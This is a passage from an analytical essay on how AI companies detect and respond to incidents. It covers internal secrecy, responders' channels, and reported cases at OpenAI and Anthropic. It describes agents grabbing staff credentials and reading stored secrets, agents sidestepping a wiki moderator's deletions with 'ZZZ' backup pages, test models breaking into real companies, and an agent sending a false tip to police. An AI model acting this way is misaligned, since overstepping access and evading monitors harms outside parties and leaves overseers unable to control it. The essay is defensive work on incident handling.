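By late August, OpenAI's lawyers had reason to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and experts such as the security firm CrowdStrike were assisting them. This arrangement is common after a breach, and interviews with breach lawyers suggest that it can limit what investigators write down.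 It doesn't show that OpenAI's lawyers blocked an inquiry. A dated request for a wider search, with the reply, would be much better evidence of whether they did.

Fortune reports that after the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI if it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The refusal is weak evidence about what employees knew, because OpenAI could have briefed its whole security staff on the wiki and still refused to answer Congress.

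### Faulty answers at Anthropic

Access limits slowed the response to an incident at Anthropic in 2025. In August and early September, three separate faults in the company's systems made some of its Claude models give worse answers. Some users saw stray Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies.

In a postmortem published that September, Anthropic said its privacy and security controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those users haven't submitted as feedback. The controls protected customers but also kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed in order to identify or reproduce the bugs.

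One fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. An engineer who sent that model 50 test questions would have had only a one-in-three chance of triggering the fault, and might not have noticed that an answer was slightly worse. She could have found the fault much faster by reading the conversations that users were complaining about.

Even here, restricted access was only part of the problem. Anthropic's tests failed to detect the decline that users were reporting, and the three faults overlapped, so complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints increased on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers, even though someone there knew about the change.

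No adversary was involved, so Anthropic had no reason to hide the bugs from its engineers. The restricted information was customers' conversations, which most customers had not agreed to let engineers read. Anthropic therefore encouraged users to send in examples of bad answers, and planned tools for investigating their feedback while preserving privacy. Another company could ask each user who complains for permission to read the conversation, which would give engineers the most useful conversations and keep the rest private.

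### Evidence in other people's hands

An AI company may also be unaware of an incident because only people outside the company have seen the evidence. On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and disclosed it in an October report on unintended actions by its models. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

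The three-failure distinction doesn't quite fit this case because, as far as the public record shows, nobody at Anthropic had information to withhold, pass on or misjudge before September 28. Adding people to an incident channel can't help before anyone knows there is an incident, but regular reviews of what agents have done on outside websites might. With monthly reviews, for example, a reviewer could have found the tip within about 30 days if they recognised it as a problem.

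The wiki moderator and the police in Philadelphia both received messages from an AI agent and treated them as spam. That was sensible, but it didn't alert the company responsible. When a test needs internet access, the company could label its agents' traffic with a name and a contact address so that a moderator knows whom to contact. This would not work for an agent that hides its identity, but it would help with agents that reach the wrong site by mistake.

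Contractors can hold important information too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its own models to the same error by Irregular.

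A contractor that finds a faulty setting in one client's test can check its other clients' tests without revealing anything about the first client's model. The AI companies have no such route for sharing among themselves. Contracts that forbid a contractor to discuss a client's incidents should make an exception for this. There is no evidence that confidentiality delayed the discovery of Irregular's mistake. The Inquirer reports that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic did not notice the escapes at first. Critics it interviewed blamed haste and poor monitoring of tests.

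### The 2023 forum breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that he took details from those discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

OpenAI told its staff about a 2023 breach but did not tell the public. Executives announced it at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*. The board also learned of it that month. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company chose not to disclose the breach more widely because the hacker had not stolen customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties.

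The breach became public in July 2024, when two people familiar with it described it to The New York Times. Although the whole company knew, it had stayed secret for about 15 months. At the illustrative leak rate of one person in 500, a group of 400 would have a 55% chance of at least one leak, so this outcome is unsurprising and doesn't prove that briefing everyone is safe. Still, the case is mildly reassuring if responders need only two weeks of secrecy.

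Telling the staff also exposed the decision to criticism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, argued that the breach had implications for national security and raised concerns about the company's protections. If executives had told only a small group, they might have avoided that argument, but they might also have missed a chance to learn that they had underestimated the problem. The breach caused no known harm to national security, so whether they underestimated it is still a matter of opinion.

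Telling employees at a meeting was also sensible. The hacker had been reading an employee forum, so if OpenAI had announced the news there, he could have learned what the company knew. At a meeting, employees could hear the news and ask questions in person, without using the compromised system.

### When the model can read the channel

An agent may read responders' messages simply because it is searching for anything that could help it finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging platform and gained access to it. On July 19 they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials connected to the company's security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert more than two and a half hours earlier, and responders began stopping the runs nearly three hours after the agents read the secrets.

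During an incident, responders can't be sure how far an agent's access extends. If it has administrator access to part of the company's network, they should assume it can read anything those permissions open, including a private six-person chat. But a credential doesn't prove that the agent read a conversation or interfered with a monitor.

People could also expose a company's messages without an agent's help. According to 杨, independent researchers told the Times that they had recently found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. The company said it acts promptly when researchers report a flaw. A capable agent might find a similar flaw by itself.

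An agent may also learn about a response indirectly. Many companies let AI assistants summarise meetings and search documents, and the assistant may run on the same model that responders are investigating. Notes left in shared storage can also reach later agents. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. If a company trains a new model on its internal documents, that model could learn from the incident file which signs exposed the previous one.

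Responders can reveal their plans through their actions, even if they write nothing down. On June 19 the agents on the German wiki noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ" so that these would be deleted last. Using a private channel would not have hidden the deletions. Responders who want to remove an agent's access may do better to prepare several steps quietly and take them all at once.

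An out-of-band channel for this kind of incident needs accounts and devices separate from the company's ordinary login system, and the channel must have no AI assistant connected to it. Investigators who want an AI model to help read the logs can use one that has no network access and isn't closely related to the suspect model. These precautions make little sense for a problem like the faulty answers from Anthropic's models, because nothing was trying to evade the engineers.

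A private channel also shuts out people with useful knowledge. The internal team that saw the message board in May would not have been on a phone call among security leaders in July. Responders could post a short notice on the ordinary staff channel asking anyone who had seen agents misuse a particular service to call a number. An agent might read the notice and learn that staff were investigating, but not what they planned to do. That risk becomes small if responders can first find and pause every copy of the agent.
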